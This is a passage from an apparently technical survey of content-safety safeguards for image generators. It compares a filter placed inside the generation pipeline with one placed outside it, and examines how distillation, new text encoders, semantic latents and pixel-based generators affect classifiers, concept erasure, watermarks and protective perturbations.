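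Either system is far safer than none, and the two differ little on safety. Out of 10,000 requests, the inside checks made 157 more safe on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and between 0 and 29 more on the other four generators. In a manual audit of about 1,000 pictures, the vision-language model that labelled them was more than 98% accurate, so its error rate could be about as large as the 1% to 3% of requests that each system failed to make safe. The researchers also generated every picture from the same random seed, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

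The difference in benign disturbance is much larger, but the two systems have different policies, so this difference does not show that checks work better inside the pipeline. The system outside the pipeline refuses every prompt that its classifier rates 3 or higher for sexual content, or 2 or higher for gore, on scales from 0 to 5. InGuard sends prompts to be edited at the same levels and refuses them only at thresholds that its developers set separately for each generator. It never refuses a prompt just for naming a controlled character.

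This difference in policy could explain most of the gap. The outside classifier wrongly flags 8.0% of harmless prompts, none of which produces a picture. That is close to the total disturbance of 9.3% to 10.6%. InGuard's classifier wrongly flags 3.8% to 6.6%, but most of those prompts still produce a picture that matches the request. An operator could probably recover much of the benefit by keeping the outside classifier and using its labels to trigger InGuard's edits.

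Nor did moving the second check from the finished picture to the latent reduce false alarms. When Wang and colleagues tested the detectors alone on Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector disturbed 9.4% of harmless cases and the image classifier 8.8%. (These rates must cover a broader set of requests than the table does, since they exceed the disturbance from the entire inside system.)

But the comparison may understate what users gain from editing, because benign disturbance leaves out prompts that sound risky but produce a harmless picture. The outside system refuses every one of these that it flags. To isolate the effect of location, researchers would have to give both systems the same thresholds and responses and then move one check at a time.

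InGuard, the inside system, is smaller because it reuses the generator's own text encoder. It adds about 100 million parameters, compared with 371 million for the outside system. But it depends on the generator, so it needed a new prompt classifier for each text encoder and a new detector for each latent format. The outside prompt classifier works on words, so a single version served all five models.

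A safety measure can also act inside the pipeline without being part of the model. InGuard leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and attaches its detector to the sampler through software hooks. For someone who downloads the weights, the detector is a separate component, just like a filter on the finished picture.

### Fewer steps and no unguided prediction

Developers speed up generators with guidance distillation, which removes the separate prediction without a prompt, and step distillation, which reduces the number of steps. A model can have one without the other. FLUX.2 [dev] has distilled guidance, but its example code uses 50 steps. The distilled version of FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 16 steps, compared with 50 for the base version.

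Safe Latent Diffusion, CSTI and ESD all lose a signal they need when the pipeline doesn't produce an unguided prediction. An operator could run the denoiser again with an empty prompt, but a distilled model's output already includes guidance, so the old formulas and thresholds would not apply. OPSD-Erase is less affected because it compares two steps that both use a prompt.

Using fewer sampling steps mainly weakens safeguards that act gradually. Three of the four recommended settings for Safe Latent Diffusion include a warm-up of 7 to 15 steps, which is longer than an entire 4-step run. In such a run, the middle period, when Tinaz and colleagues could best change a picture's style, lasts only one or two steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) addresses few-step models by editing the velocity.

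Latent detectors still work with fewer steps, as tests of InGuard and EDGE-Shield on the nine-step Z-Image-Turbo showed. However, developers would need to retrain or recalibrate a detector, because the estimates differ from those of the original model.

Stopping early saves less time when the model is distilled. In NVIDIA's measurements, the distilled FLUX 3 Image Klein generated a picture in 0.55 seconds on a data-centre processor and in 8.9 seconds on a mid-range gaming card. If denoising takes nearly all of that time, stopping halfway saves about 0.27 seconds on the faster processor. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the average saving is 0.02 × 0.27 = 0.005 seconds per request. The detector runs on every request, so it would save time overall only if it took less than 5 milliseconds.

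Safeguards at the start and end of the pipeline carry over most easily when a model is distilled to run in fewer steps, because this distillation can leave the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), for example, distilled FLUX.1-dev by training additional weights only in the attention and feed-forward layers of its transformer blocks. A prompt classifier, a watermark in the decoder and a filter on the finished image would all fit the faster model without changes.

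Safety training in the denoiser's weights is less certain to survive, since distillation trains those weights further. Developers have some control through their choice of data. *Haste Makes Waste?* excluded pictures with a sexual-content score of 0.2 or more and still kept over 90% of the dataset. Results from Black Forest Labs suggest that safety training can survive distillation. Cinder tested checkpoints before, during and after distillation, and the klein models, which include step-distilled versions, had the fewest failures in the FLUX.2 family, though smaller models may also fail less often because they are less capable.

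### Text encoders that also understand pictures

A filter on the user's words carries over to a generator with any text encoder. Classifiers on the prompt embedding need retraining because a new encoder produces vectors of a different size and meaning, but this is a modest job. In *InGuard*, the type of encoder made practically no difference to accuracy. Classifiers correctly classified the level of sexual content for 93.2% to 93.6% of prompts in generators with vision-language encoders, and for 93.0% to 93.8% in generators with text-only language models.

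Projection methods such as SAGE need new settings for each generator but no retraining, since a new encoder can produce vectors for the same list of unwanted phrases. Retrained text encoders such as SafeText and ShieldCLIP are the hardest to move. Their parameters belong to CLIP, so developers would have to repeat the training on a much larger network and check that it had not damaged that network's ability to follow long instructions.

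Some generators have more than one text encoder. HunyuanImage-2.1 combines a vision-language model with ByT5, a language model that processes text byte by byte. If a safety measure edits only the first encoder's vectors, the second encoder can still pass on the original wording. SAGE had its lowest success rate and highest benign disturbance on this generator, although nobody has tested whether the second encoder was the reason.

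When the encoder also receives the user's picture, a classifier trained only on written prompts may misjudge the combined embedding. It would need training examples that pair uploaded pictures with instructions, including explicit photographs with harmless instructions.

### Latents that describe what a picture contains

Conventional latent diffusion models use an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce images. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2025) instead uses a frozen encoder pretrained to represent the contents of images, such as DINOv2, and trains only a decoder to turn its output back into pixels. This produces a semantic latent space, where images with similar contents tend to have similar latents.

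With one version of DINOv2, a 256 × 256 picture becomes a 16 × 16 grid with 768 numbers per cell. That gives 196,608 values, the same as the number of colour values in the picture. The benefit of these latents therefore comes from how they organise the information rather than from a smaller size.

Safety researchers have worked mainly with conventional autoencoders, so the effects of semantic latents on safety measures still have to be inferred. Latent detectors should become easier to train, because InGuard's first training stage teaches a detector to extract a picture's meaning from its latent, and a semantic latent already contains much of that meaning. If several generators shared the same frozen encoder, a detector trained for one might also need less adaptation for the others.

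FlowGuard's linear map could become less useful if the generator uses a semantic latent. The map works because the channels of an ordinary latent are closely related to the colours in each block of pixels. In a semantic latent, much of the information in each cell is about the object it belongs to, so a linear map might recover only a poor picture. A detector that reads the latent directly would avoid this problem.

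Protective perturbations made for the old encoder might have little effect on the new one, so they would need to be recomputed. One protected copy could then work against every editor that shares the new encoder, as one did against the three FLUX.2 editors. Decoder watermarks also need to be retrained for the new decoder. Measures that act on the prompt or the finished picture are unaffected.

### Generators that work directly on pixels

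Some recent generators have no encoder or decoder. In *Back to Basics* (2025), Tianhong Li and Kaiming He argue that a denoiser should predict the clean picture instead of the noise or velocity. Real pictures occupy a small, structured part of the space of all possible pixel values, whereas noise fills the whole space, so a network of limited size can represent the clean picture more easily. Their transformer divides a picture into large patches, such as 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 colour values per patch), and needs no compressed latent.

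With the flow-matching notation used earlier, the sampler can calculate the velocity from the predicted picture x̂₁:

v = (x̂₁ − xₜ) / (1 − t)

In the earlier example, a value of 0.04 at t = 0.4 and a predicted clean value of 1.0 give the same velocity as before, (1.0 − 0.04) / 0.6 = 1.6. However, the network now outputs the clean estimate directly, and that estimate already consists of pixels.

That simplifies checks during generation, because an ordinary image classifier could examine the estimate at any step without a decoder, a linear map or a special input layer. The classifier would still need training on early estimates, which are blurred averages of the pictures that might result. A detector built for latents would no longer be usable, but its labelled prompts could still be used to generate new training pictures.

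Stable Signature also could not be used in a pixel-based generator, which has no decoder to fine-tune. A developer could train the denoiser to add the mark or stamp it on the finished picture, but only the trained denoiser would carry the mark in its weights. Marks in the starting noise would remain possible in principle, since a pixel-based generator also starts from noise.

If image editors adopted pixel-based models, photograph owners would lose the most. Protective perturbations had almost no effect on the pixel-based models that Xue and Chen tested, so a photograph protected against today's editors would probably be as easy to alter as any other.

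Guidance and concept erasure do not depend on a latent, so developers could apply both to pixels after adjusting the formulas and retraining. Filters on the training data need no change. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes a large pixel-based generator, reports using a pretrained classifier to remove potentially inappropriate pictures before training, as developers of latent models do.
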